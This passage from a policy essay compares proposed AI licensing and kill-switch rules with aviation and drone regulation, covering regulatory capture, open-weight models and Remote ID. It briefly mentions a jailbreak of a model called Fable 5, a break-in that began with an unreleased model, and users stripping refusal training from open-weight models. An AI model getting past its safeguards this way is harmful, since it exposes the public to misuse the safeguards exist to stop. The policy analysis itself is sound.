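A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. After each order, the Secretary would have to report the reasons to Congress, a fuller explanation than Anthropic received in June.

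The bill may cover neither the Fable 5 episode nor the break-in at Hugging Face, although its sponsors say it addresses both. Its list of incidents doesn't include bypassing a model's safeguards, and the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is how Amazon found its jailbreak. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach also began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue test, read literally, creates another gap, because a model released three days ago earned nothing last year. Homeland Security could close that gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

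The emergency power also becomes available later than the FAA's, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred, while the FAA could act when it only suspected a common cause. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in January, but in late November the bill was still in committee.

### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in less than five hours. No airline could ground its fleet that fast without stranding passengers. But such a fast withdrawal also disrupts anyone who relies on the model. A company whose software depends on it may have to switch to another model and repeat its own tests. A hospital and a power company could lose the same service at the same time. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about the House bill.

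A shutdown doesn't have to be total. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. Similarly, Anthropic's new classifier already sends the requests it blocks to the older Opus 4.8. If the government was satisfied that the classifier worked, an order could have required Anthropic to reroute hacking requests this way and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

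Officials could also copy the FAA's exceptions. The FAA let aircraft complete their flights, and officials could likewise let a model finish jobs where stopping halfway would do more harm. The FAA also allowed test flights so that engineers could fix the MAX, but the June letter kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from both models. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### An open-weight model has no off switch

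None of this works once a developer has published a model's parameters. A government can order the developer to remove the files and order websites and cloud companies in its own country to stop offering them. But copies will remain on private computers and abroad, and there is no record of who has them.

Suppose that 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them delete it when told to. That leaves 1,000 copies:

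100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

If airlines had grounded only 99 per cent of their MAX aircraft under the 2019 order, they would still have removed about 99 per cent of the danger. But deleting 99 per cent of the copies of a model might achieve almost nothing, because the people most likely to keep a copy are those who want to misuse it, and each of them can make more.

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly addresses hosted systems, though it requires Homeland Security to consider how a developer makes its parameters available. A government can ground an open-weight model only before the developer publishes it. Open-weight models also limit what grounding another model can achieve. In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. Moonshot usually publishes its models' parameters, so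 even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would probably have left attackers with another way to find those vulnerabilities.

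## Would licensing protect the companies already in the lead?

While Fable 5 was out of service in June 2026, its users had to go back to an older model or try a competitor's. Any rule about who may sell a product helps some companies at the expense of others. Critics of licensing suspect that it would mostly help the companies already in the lead, and they note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for strict rules.

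Their suspicion rests on three claims:

- Approval has fixed costs. A company needs test staff, lawyers and documents whether it earns $100 million or $100 billion, so the cost weighs more on the small one.
- Established companies help to write the standards, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology. They can steer the rules towards what they already do.
- Delay favours whoever already has a product on sale.

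Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, made the first two claims about AI, arguing that big companies can pay for both the licence and the lobbying that shapes its terms. Aviation offers evidence on all three claims, but people often misread it because the US government used to license airlines for two different reasons.

### Forty years without a new major airline

Between 1938 and 1978, an American airline that wanted to fly between states needed an economic licence as well as safety approval. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) issued the licences and decided which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. Applicants had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required their service, and the airlines already on a route could argue that it didn't.

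According to GAO, the CAB received 79 applications from 1938 onward to start trunk airlines, which served major cities, and approved none because it wanted to protect existing airlines from competition. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* gives the same number but starts the count in 1950. It also notes that 86 airlines of other kinds entered the market, so the CAB kept newcomers off the most valuable routes but not out of the industry.

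A few airlines avoided the CAB by flying only within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas still had to meet federal safety rules, but they could choose their own routes and charged much less than the interstate airlines. Their success helped persuade Congress to abolish the economic licence in 1978.

The Airline Deregulation Act removed the limits on entry, routes and fares but did not affect federal safety regulation, as TRB's *Ensuring Competitive Pricing of Commercial Aviation* explains. The number of airlines with scheduled interstate flights rose from 30 in 1978 to 37 in 1984, according to GAO. Every newcomer still needed certified aircraft, licensed pilots and an operating certificate, so safety certification had evidently not kept them out before deregulation.

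Many of the new airlines soon failed, along with old ones such as Eastern and Pan Am (GAO's *Barriers to Entry in the Airline Industry*). In 1992, a man who had started an airline in 1985 complained in The American Prospect that new entrants had become scarce. Newcomers struggled to get take-off and landing slots at the busiest airports, where the older airlines held most of them. An advantage granted by a government can last for decades after the government stops granting it. American, Delta and United, the three largest US airlines in 2026, all received their original licences automatically because they were already flying when the 1938 law passed.

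None of the 2026 AI proposals would let an agency ask whether the market needs another developer. Congress should explicitly forbid agencies from asking this, because a regulator that is allowed to consider the health of the companies it oversees can easily end up protecting them.

### The price of certifying an airliner

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and all of their products need safety certificates, but the certificates are not clearly to blame for the lack of competition. Dourado writes in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that developing an airliner through certification can cost billions of dollars. That figure includes designing the aircraft and building and flying prototypes, and a sensible manufacturer would do much of the testing even if no law required it.

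Estimates for medicines have the same problem. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a median of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market as evidence that approval creates barriers. That figure is an estimate for all research and development, including work that any drug company would have to do even without an approval requirement. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main cost of approval comes from the experiments done before the agency's decision. The regulator causes only the part of that cost spent on experiments the company would otherwise have skipped.

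Scale also keeps manufacturers out. In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time total output doubled. If that holds, and a newcomer is building its tenth airliner while a competitor builds its thousandth, the competitor is 6.6 doublings ahead and needs less than a quarter of the labour:

0.8^6.6 ≈ 0.23

Two attempts to enter the market show both barriers. Japan's Mitsubishi launched a regional jet in 2008 and abandoned it in 2023 without a type certificate. It had to redesign wiring and move equipment late in the project to meet certification requirements, partly because its engineers had little experience with certification. Dourado notes that a new airliner company might have to hire engineers with that experience away from Boeing or Airbus.

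Certification was a serious obstacle for Mitsubishi, but Bombardier, a Canadian company, gave up control of its C Series airliner even after getting it certified in 2015 and 2016. The project had gone about $2 billion over budget, and the government of Quebec had to put in $1 billion. Boeing then asked for US duties on the aircraft. It eventually lost that case, but by then Airbus had agreed to take over the programme for a token payment. Airbus had entered the market in the 1970s with large loans from European governments.

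Certification favours established manufacturers in a way that has little to do with cost. A newcomer's first airliner has to meet all of today's rules, while Boeing could certify the 737 MAX partly under older rules by amending an existing certificate. In December 2022, Congress also exempted the last two MAX versions from a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems, in return for other safety improvements.

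Staged review of AI models would create a similar advantage, because a newcomer's first model would always need the full review and an established developer's next version often wouldn't. An agency could reduce the advantage by reviewing newcomers first when it has a queue.

### Small aircraft and lighter rules

Certification probably matters more for small aircraft because their manufacturers have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Companies rarely publish what certification alone costs them, so the evidence is indirect. Dourado blames the stagnation of personal flying on 70 years of bad policy and points to stricter certification rules in 1945 and 1965.

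The dates don't fit very well, since American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978, long after both changes. By 1994 they delivered fewer than 1,000. Many people in the industry blamed lawsuits for the collapse, and that year Congress limited claims over older aircraft. Certification may still have discouraged new designs, since a company could keep selling old ones under their existing certificates.

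The FAA has accepted part of the criticism and relaxed its rules for small aircraft twice:

- Part 23 of its regulations covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats. In 2017, the FAA replaced many detailed design requirements with statements of the result it wanted, and let manufacturers use standards agreed by industry bodies to get there.
- Light-sport aircraft have needed no type certificate since the category began in 2004, although they must meet industry standards. A rule called MOSAIC, which the FAA adopted in July 2025, greatly enlarged the category. It removed the weight limit of 1,320 pounds, raised the speed limit from 120 to 250 knots and allowed aeroplanes to have four seats instead of two. The part of the rule that covers new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so nobody knows yet how many new manufacturers it will attract.

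The FAA expects MOSAIC to improve safety. People who can't afford a certified aircraft can build an experimental one from a kit, but in most years kit-built aircraft have had about twice the fatal accident rate of light-sport aircraft. If light-sport aircraft become cheaper and more useful, some of these people will choose one instead. Similarly, if approval makes hosted AI models much more expensive or restrictive, some businesses will run an open-weight model with no safeguards.

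These lighter rules depend on the aircraft and not on the maker's finances, unlike the exemptions in most of the AI proposals of 2026.

### The argument moves to AI

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They thought this would make AI more dangerous as well as more expensive. If thousands of apps use one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, and a job applicant whom it wrongly rejects once may be rejected everywhere. They also saw lobbying for licensing as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agency meant to oversee them.

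The same essay claims that governments couldn't enforce a licence, because training keeps getting cheaper. Its example is Falcon, an open-weight model trained in two months on 384 specialised chips, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. This weakens the claim about concentration, because if anyone can build a good model for $1 million and ignore the law, a licence gives the leading companies little protection. Both claims can be true only if honest companies obey while others don't, which would be the worst outcome for both safety and competition.

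Guha and colleagues, a mostly Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists, warn that licensing could act as a partial ban if its requirements were too strict, and that established companies can bear the costs most easily. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) had made the argument more briefly. Guha and colleagues also cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licenses for healthcare jobs.

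But much of their evidence concerns occupations and medicines, and some of it favours licensing. Service quality improved after states began licensing healthcare jobs they had not previously regulated. Other studies they cite found that the gains shrink as requirements get stricter. A modest licence might therefore be worth having even if a demanding one isn't.

Critics raised the concern again when the proposals became more specific. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. When Amodei published his FAA-style plan the following June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft from Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Washington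 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

We can't learn much about a rule's effects from an executive's motives. Amodei could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still propose a law that happens to suit Anthropic, because he is most familiar with the tests Anthropic already runs. Asking what the law would cost his competitors is more useful.

### The same bill for a small developer and a large one

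Supporters usually reply that small companies would be exempt. Lawfare quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic "put a particular focus on trying to minimize collateral damage" to them, and reports that start-ups dispute how well this works.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what compliance would cost, so the figure used here is an assumption. The earlier section on evaluators estimated that government reviews would need about 13 specialists for each of five developers. If each specialist costs $1 million a year, including computing, and the developer pays for them and for as many of its own staff, at the same cost, to prepare the material, each developer would spend $26 million a year, or roughly $25 million.

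| Developer's annual revenue | $25 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 5% |
| $5 billion | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | 0.05% |

For the same compliance cost, a developer at Anthropic's $500 million revenue line would lose a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as one with $50 billion. That ratio is the same whatever the cost, but it matters more as the cost rises. A company that trains frontier models could probably absorb a cost of 5 per cent of its revenue. If compliance cost $100 million, the larger developer would lose only 0.2 per cent of its revenue, but the smaller one would lose 20 per cent, which could well decide whether it survives.

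The line also penalises growth just above it. If a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs another $125 million in revenue to recover the $25 million:

25 ÷ 0.20 = 125

It would therefore make less profit with revenue of $600 million than with $499 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $625 million in about four months, so it would hardly care. A slower-growing company might hold back sales or sell itself to a competitor. Duties that increase in steps, as in the FRONTIER Act, make the jump at each threshold smaller.

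Waiting may cost a newcomer more than compliance. Take a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research and has nothing on sale yet. During a 60-day review, it would spend about $164 million:

1,000 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 164

Not all of that is wasted, since the newcomer's researchers can work on the next model. But an established developer would keep earning money from its last model while it waited. The newcomer is at this disadvantage only if developers have to wait for approval, as they would under the American AI Security Act. If regulators instead had a power to block models, a newcomer could start selling at once, so whether developers must wait by default affects competition as well as safety.

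### Who slips past the line, and who can't meet it

Exempting small companies from licensing helps competition but leaves a safety gap. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so market power doesn't reliably predict who will build the next important model. A regulator could close the gap by testing any model that shows dangerous abilities, whoever made it, and paying for the test if the company is small. The FAA is a partial precedent, because it generally doesn't charge American manufacturers for its own certification work.

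Open-weight developers may earn too little from a model they give away to reach a revenue threshold. But if a rule does cover them, they can't comply with a duty to monitor users or withdraw the model. Such a duty would effectively ban publishing powerful models, and companies that sell hosted access would lose their cheapest competitors. The ban might still be justified if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. In that case, legislators should defend it as a ban and apply it only to models that fail a test for that danger.

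If American companies had to wait for approval while customers could freely download a Chinese model, licensing would hurt the leading American companies instead of protecting them. If the government responded by blocking foreign models, it would give those companies the kind of protection that the Civil Aeronautics Board gave the trunk airlines.

No threshold protects a company from a hostile or greedy administration. In 1973, American Airlines admitted that it had illegally given $55,000 to President Nixon's re-election campaign. The fundraiser who asked for the money was Nixon's personal lawyer, whose firm also represented United Airlines. At the time, the government decided which routes American could fly, and the airline's chairman said he had feared what might happen if he refused.

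AI companies have a more recent reason to worry. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic two days after Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026. Anthropic had just asked for a power to block models when it became the first target of an improvised one. The protection against political favouritism that Amodei asks for would help, but an official could still delay one company's review. Publishing each developer's waiting times would make such delays easier to spot.

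### When a certificate helps the newcomer

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Carson Ezell, has long argued that regulatory approval can create a market as well as restrict one. Patients can't tell a safe medicine from a dangerous one by looking at it. If no regulator checked, they would have little reason to pay more for a well-tested drug, and careful companies would lose sales to careless ones. FDA approval lets a doctor prescribe a drug from a company that neither doctor nor patient has heard of.

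Passengers treat airlines in much the same way. Few investigate a new airline's maintenance before they buy a ticket, because they assume that the FAA has done it. A certificate therefore helps new airlines, but only while people trust it. ValuJet, which began flying in 1993, grew very quickly on that trust. In 1996 one of its jets caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and the NTSB criticised the FAA's supervision as well as the airline. ValuJet later merged with a smaller airline and dropped its name.

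Requiring approval can also make companies more careful. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company expects to seek approval many times, and that a good reputation can make later approvals faster and more likely. AI developers release models far more often, so they would have even more to lose by hiding a bad result.

Unfortunately, the same reputation gives established companies an advantage over newcomers. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) used a mathematical model to argue that approval can favour established producers even when no company has captured the regulator. Officials who want to avoid a disaster will ask more questions of a company they don't know. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may depend partly on having few companies to watch, which would give an agency a reason to prefer a concentrated industry.

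It isn't clear how much trust an AI certificate would create. A bank choosing between a well-known developer and an unknown one might value an official finding that the unknown developer's model resists hacking. But if the certificate covered only catastrophic risks, the bank still wouldn't know whether the model calculates accurately, so it would probably choose the well-known developer.

### Evidence that could decide it

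Aviation suggests looking at what happens to entry when one kind of rule changes and the others stay the same. AI has no such history, and with about five frontier developers in the United States, a single new company would change the total by 20 per cent. Regulators could still learn a good deal within a few years if they collected the right figures from the start:

- what each covered developer spends on compliance beyond the tests it would have run anyway;
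- how long newcomers and established developers wait for a decision on models of similar ability;
- whether companies bunch just below a revenue line;
- how often a requirement written with the leading companies' help finds a real danger in somebody's model;
- whether customers buy from unfamiliar developers more readily after approval.

High compliance costs and long waits for newcomers would support the critics, particularly if the tests rarely found anything. If compliance costs stayed near $25 million and approved newcomers won customers, the price of computing power would be a much more likely explanation for why so few companies reach the frontier. California could start by asking large developers what they have spent on compliance, because its law already applies to them.

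## What do drones show about regulating a cheap and widely held technology?

Most proposals for licensing AI would apply to a few large companies that a regulator could easily find. Aviation used to be similarly small, because aircraft were expensive and pilots spent months learning to fly them. Around 2013, manufacturers began selling camera drones to the public for less than $1,000, and they released better ones almost every year. A buyer with no training could launch one from a back garden minutes after opening the box.

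### From exemptions to a rulebook

The FAA at first treated commercial drones like other aircraft and exempted their operators case by case. A 2012 law let the government decide that a particular drone operation was safe enough without the usual certificates. The first exemptions for film and television work went to six companies in September 2014, and within two years the FAA had granted more than 5,000. Operators generally still needed an ordinary pilot's licence, even to photograph houses.

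The same law forbade the FAA to make new rules about model aircraft flown for fun. But in December 2015, as pilots reported more and more drones near airports, the FAA told hobbyists with drones over 250 grams to register. Owners registered 181,000 drones within weeks, according to HSToday's *FAA*. By 8 February 2016, seven weeks after the register opened, the US had more registered drones than registered piloted aircraft (The American Genius' *Already more drones registered in the US than actual piloted aircraft*).

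John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the registration rule for hobby drones in court. In May 2017, a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *Taylor v. Huerta* because, whatever its merits as policy, Congress had clearly forbidden it. Congress restored registration that December in a defence bill, and in 2018 it repealed the ban on rules for hobby drones.

Commercial operators had meanwhile got a general rule, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, which took effect in August 2016. It lets anyone who passes a written test fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business, generally below 400 feet and within sight. The test replaced the pilot's licence, and the pilot doesn't need a medical examination. Flights near many airports need permission, but software can grant most requests within seconds by checking them against a map of safe heights. The FAA processed 688,716 of these authorisations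 in the first 11 months of 2025, according to DroneXL (2026).

Part 107 was much less useful to companies that wanted to inspect long pipelines or deliver parcels. A pilot who couldn't see the drone needed an individual waiver, and National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes these waivers as few and complicated to get. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. The maker would declare that its drone met industry standards accepted by the FAA. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company flying the drone, which would need a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate.

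The FAA already had some experience from its BEYOND programme, whose participants had made more than 48,000 such flights (ExecutiveGov, *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*). But Part 108 would also make some piloted aircraft give way to drones unless they broadcast their own position, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this provision. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a White House office had been reviewing the rule since July and was still doing so four days before the deadline.

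### Regulating the flight instead of the design

A small drone needs no type certificate under Part 107, so the FAA doesn't examine its motors or software before it goes on sale. The rules instead limit how much damage the drone can do if it fails. Drones crash fairly often, but a light one that stays low, in sight and away from crowds can crash without hurting anybody.

The 250-gram line came from a calculation of this kind. A government task force in 2015 estimated that a falling drone of that weight would reach about 25 metres a second, which gives it an energy of

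½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

The task force thought that an object with about this much energy had a roughly 30 per cent chance of killing a person it hit on the head. Even assuming that such drones failed once every 100 hours over a crowded city, it expected fewer than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours. The assumptions were rough, but anyone could dispute them, and owners could check a drone's weight on a kitchen scale.

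The FAA applies more scrutiny to flights that could do more harm. Since 2021, it has sorted drones that fly over people by how badly they would injure someone they hit, and the makers of all but the lightest have to show that their drones meet the injury limit. Some delivery drones have type certificates.

The European Union based its drone rules on this idea. The rules, which took effect at the end of 2020, divide flights into three categories.

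| EU category | Typical flights | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, in sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds | No permission for the flight, but usually registration and an online test |
| Specific | Flights out of sight, or with a heavier drone | A declaration for some standard kinds of flight; otherwise, usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment |
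| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over crowds | A certified drone and operator and, where the flight needs a pilot, a licensed one |

To get an authorisation in the specific category, an operator commonly starts with the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then estimates the chance of meeting another aircraft. These factors place the flight at one of six levels, and higher levels require more and better evidence. A drone that could fly over a field without permission could need a full risk assessment to fly over a town.

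The EU also puts more duties on makers than the United States does. New drones for the open category carry a class label, and each class has its own technical requirements. Most labelled camera drones must broadcast an identity and warn the pilot about restricted airspace, and many must have a way to limit their height to 120 metres.

### Who is on the register?

In November 2025, the US drone register held 837,513 entries, and 481,760 people had remote pilot certificates, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). The number of certified pilots had risen 79 per cent from 269,030 in March 2022 (DroneXL, 2022). Hobby registrations had fallen 30 per cent, from 529,820 to 371,334.

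It is hard to tell how much of that fall is real. One hobby registration covers all of a person's drones, and registrations lapse after three years. Hobbyists don't have to register a drone of 250 grams or less, so manufacturers have designed popular models to weigh just under that limit. FAA forecasters estimated that there were 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022, about three times the number of hobby registrations that March. The register works well for identifying people who want to follow the rules, but the FAA can't use it to count drones.

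Drone operators who comply on paper may not follow the rules in flight, either. *New study shows most drones flying in controlled airspace lack FAA approval* (General Aviation News, 2020) described research around Daytona Beach, Florida, where unauthorised flights greatly outnumbered authorised ones in airspace that required permission.

A larger study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), comes from a university group that does research for the FAA. It used sensors placed mostly near airports in Indiana and Florida. Of 6,037 flights with usable height data, 1,354 went above 400 feet:

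1,354 ÷ 6,037 ≈ 22.4%

Some of these flights were probably legal, because Part 107 lets a drone fly higher near a tall building, and the reported height can be wrong by up to 150 feet. But 781 of them went above 500 feet, where they were more likely to encounter a piloted aircraft. The sensors could detect only drones that were broadcasting their identity, so the study doesn't cover pilots who chose not to broadcast.

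### A number plate with a short range

Those broadcasts are called Remote ID, which the FAA describes as a digital licence plate. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to send an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller. Owners of older drones can attach a module that sends the take-off point instead of the controller's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name, and it can pass that name to the police.

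GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes the rule's delays. The FAA proposed it on 31 December 2019 and wanted drones to send their data over the internet as well, so that officials could track flights remotely. It dropped the internet requirement from the final rule in January 2021 after meeting many difficulties it hadn't anticipated. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and pilots by September 2023. Days before the pilots' deadline, the FAA postponed enforcement until 16 March 2024, partly because shops didn't have enough add-on modules. Enforcement began more than four years after the proposal, and manufacturers released several generations of drones in that time.

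A year after enforcement began, many owners still hadn't registered any Remote ID equipment. ASSURE obtained FAA figures for April 2025 showing that the equipment was listed for 207,665 of 415,095 commercial registrations (50 per cent) and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational ones (31 per cent), or about 40 per cent overall. The figures are based on what owners entered on the register, so the share of drones broadcasting in flight could be higher or lower.

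Some makers also got the technology wrong. SkySafe, which sells drone detection, found that 43 per cent of the Parrot drones it picked up over 30 days were broadcasting identifiers in an invalid format. Rupprecht Law examined a small part of the register and found that 4,612 aircraft from four makers, about 62 per cent of those it checked, appeared not to comply. The firm complains that makers who follow the rule have higher costs than competitors who ignore it.

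Even a drone that broadcasts correctly is hard to track. The company that supplied ASSURE's sensors estimates their range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. Officials need more receivers to detect flights farther away, and the United States has no national network of them.

### Finding the pilot

Police have to act quickly to respond while a drone is in the air, because nearly 40 per cent of the flights in ASSURE's data lasted less than five minutes. Most of the local forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. In early 2024, an officer who picked up a Remote ID number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's name. These agents also dealt with drug smuggling, and according to GAO they usually answered within 48 hours.

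GAO reported in 2026 that the FAA had since built a system for looking up drone owners and had shown police how to see registration data for drones flying nearby. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to finish a related app by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for an update in 2026.

The FAA received 1,860 reports of drone sightings in a year, according to Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn’t the Same as Competent*. It announced fines for only 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, and action against the licences of eight remote pilots in 2025. Many sightings are doubtful, so the gap doesn't show how many offenders go unpunished. In April 2026, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet, but neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision.

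The most disruptive case of this kind happened at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport. On the evening of 19 December 2018, witnesses reported drones near the runway, and new sightings kept it closed for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Police considered more than 100 of the sightings credible, but nobody produced a verified photograph. The police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. They closed the case in 2019 without identifying anyone responsible.

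Remote ID might not have helped much at Gatwick. A receiver could have located a pilot who had left the broadcast on, but someone trying to close an airport would presumably switch it off. If the receiver had picked up nothing, the airport still wouldn't have known whether there was a drone.

### Limits built into the drone

A manufacturer can make some offences harder to commit without anyone having to find the pilot. DJI, the Chinese company that made about 86 to 94 per cent of the drones ASSURE detected in each month of 2024, sets a default maximum height of 500 metres (about 1,640 feet) in its app. The effect is easy to see in ASSURE's data, where nine flights peaked between 1,550 and 1,600 feet, 51 peaked between 1,600 and 1,650, and only one went higher. Dozens of pilots seem to have kept climbing until the software stopped them. Programs that remove the limit are available online,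 but hardly anyone in the sample appears to have used them.

DJI also used geofencing, in which the drone checks its position against a map and will not enter certain areas, such as those around major airports. The evidence on how well this worked is more limited. An early study reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *13 Days in May* found that geofencing had kept only two flights, or 1 per cent, on the ground, while about 6 per cent took place inside restricted zones. Geofencing may also have deterred people who saw the map and didn't try to take off, but the study couldn't count them.

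On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US flight restrictions with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It argued that the pilot is responsible for flying legally and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules. DJI was free to do this because the FAA had never required its geofencing. ASSURE's researchers expected more flights over prisons, airports and other protected places, but their data ended too early to test this.

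The timing was unfortunate because four days earlier a drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and made a hole in its wing. The aircraft landed safely, and investigators used pieces of the drone to help trace its pilot.

### What could carry over to open-weight models

GAO, ASSURE and the FAA were writing about drones, so any lesson for open-weight models is an inference. But both technologies give a capable tool to people the regulator does not know, most of whom want to do something harmless with it.

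Part 107 suggests that regulators could leave ordinary AI users alone. If everyone who ran a small open-weight model to transcribe meetings needed a licence, an agency would be swamped, as the FAA would have been if it had kept granting drone exemptions one at a time. Regulators could ask for a risk assessment only when, for example, somebody connected a model to hospital equipment or let it operate other people's computers unattended. This would work with hospitals and companies that want to stay within the law, but would do little to stop criminals.

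The lightest drones pose little risk even in criminal hands, because a 250-gram aircraft can't carry much or hit very hard. AI has no similarly simple measure of risk, since a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. The closest substitute would be to exempt any model that passed tests of whether it could help cause a short list of catastrophes, even after expert testers had removed its safeguards and trained it further. Many small models would probably pass, but someone would have to repeat the tests as methods improved.

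The height limit wouldn't work for AI either. It works for drones because most piloted aircraft stay above 500 feet except near airports, so the two mostly stay apart. A regulator couldn't similarly set aside part of the internet for risky models, and someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run it in a sandbox.

### Identity and duties on makers

Identification looks more promising for AI agents than for models. An agent could present a digital identifier when it used a website, and the site could look up who was responsible if something went wrong. Criminals would leave the identifier off, but it would still be useful for other agents to carry one. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. A bank could likewise give an unidentified agent less access and watch it more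 closely.

Finding the person behind an unidentified agent would be harder than finding a drone pilot. In half of ASSURE's flights, the drone never went more than 619 feet from its pilot, so an officer who arrived in time would have only a small area to search. The operator of an AI agent could be in another country. When someone copies a model's answer into an email or a laboratory notebook, there is no signal to detect.

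Duties on makers could reach more people. One default setting at DJI limited how high most drones in ASSURE's study could fly, and the most capable open-weight models also come from a fairly small number of developers. But users can easily remove refusal training, the nearest thing a model has to geofencing, and publish the altered model for anyone to download. Developers could make a limit harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If regulators rely on such a measure, they should make it compulsory, because a company can withdraw a voluntary one at any time.

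Regulators can also apply rules to shops and websites. Since 13 October 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, has applied its marketing rules to online marketplaces and required them to display a device's FCC identification number, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). The FCC's aim is mainly national security, but the method could suit platforms such as Hugging Face. Before hosting a powerful model, a platform could require evidence that the model had passed the tests for catastrophic abilities. This would stop casual downloads of untested models, but people could still share the files directly, and files don't pass through customs as imported drones do.

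### Why partial compliance is good enough for drones

Only about 40 per cent of drone registrations list Remote ID, and more than a fifth of the flights in one study went too high. Yet no known collision with a small civilian drone has brought down an airliner. Drone regulation can work despite frequent violations because most of them put few people at risk, and even the worst plausible accident would involve one aircraft and whoever was below it.

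If one drone owner in 10,000 were determined to do harm, a million owners would include 100 such people, and each could do only as much damage as their drones allowed. They would have to buy every extra drone, and the police could confiscate the ones they had. Cheap drones carrying explosives have proved destructive in the war in Ukraine, but even there an army has to build and replace each one.

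A million people who downloaded a dangerous model would also include 100 who meant harm, but each of them could copy it for free. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so cloud companies might notice some of the 100, but a smaller model could run undetected on a laptop. If a model could help make a biological weapon, one success among the 100 might do more damage than all the drone accidents in history, and a fine afterwards would not make up for it.

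Drone rules are therefore a reasonable pattern for open-weight models whose worst misuse would do limited harm. For the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, testing has to come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies. Regulators should not apply the lighter rules to a model just because it is small or cheap.

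## Could AI safety rules cross borders as aviation's do?

A government can make only the developers within its reach test their AI models before publishing them, and its citizens can still download models that other developers publish. Aircraft cross borders too, but countries rely on each other's checks. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, France normally accepts the certificate Kenya issued for the aircraft and the licences it issued to the pilots.

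### Why a Kenyan certificate counts in France

The arrangement goes back to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which more than 50 nations negotiated in Chicago in late 1944. The talks were bad-tempered, according to a November 2026 essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook. The United States led in building aircraft and wanted its airlines to fly as freely as possible. Britain feared that American airlines would take over the world's routes, and wanted an international authority to allocate them and regulate fares. The delegates left those questions to deals between pairs of countries, which still settle them. They agreed far more easily on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

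The safety system that grew out of the Convention has five steps:

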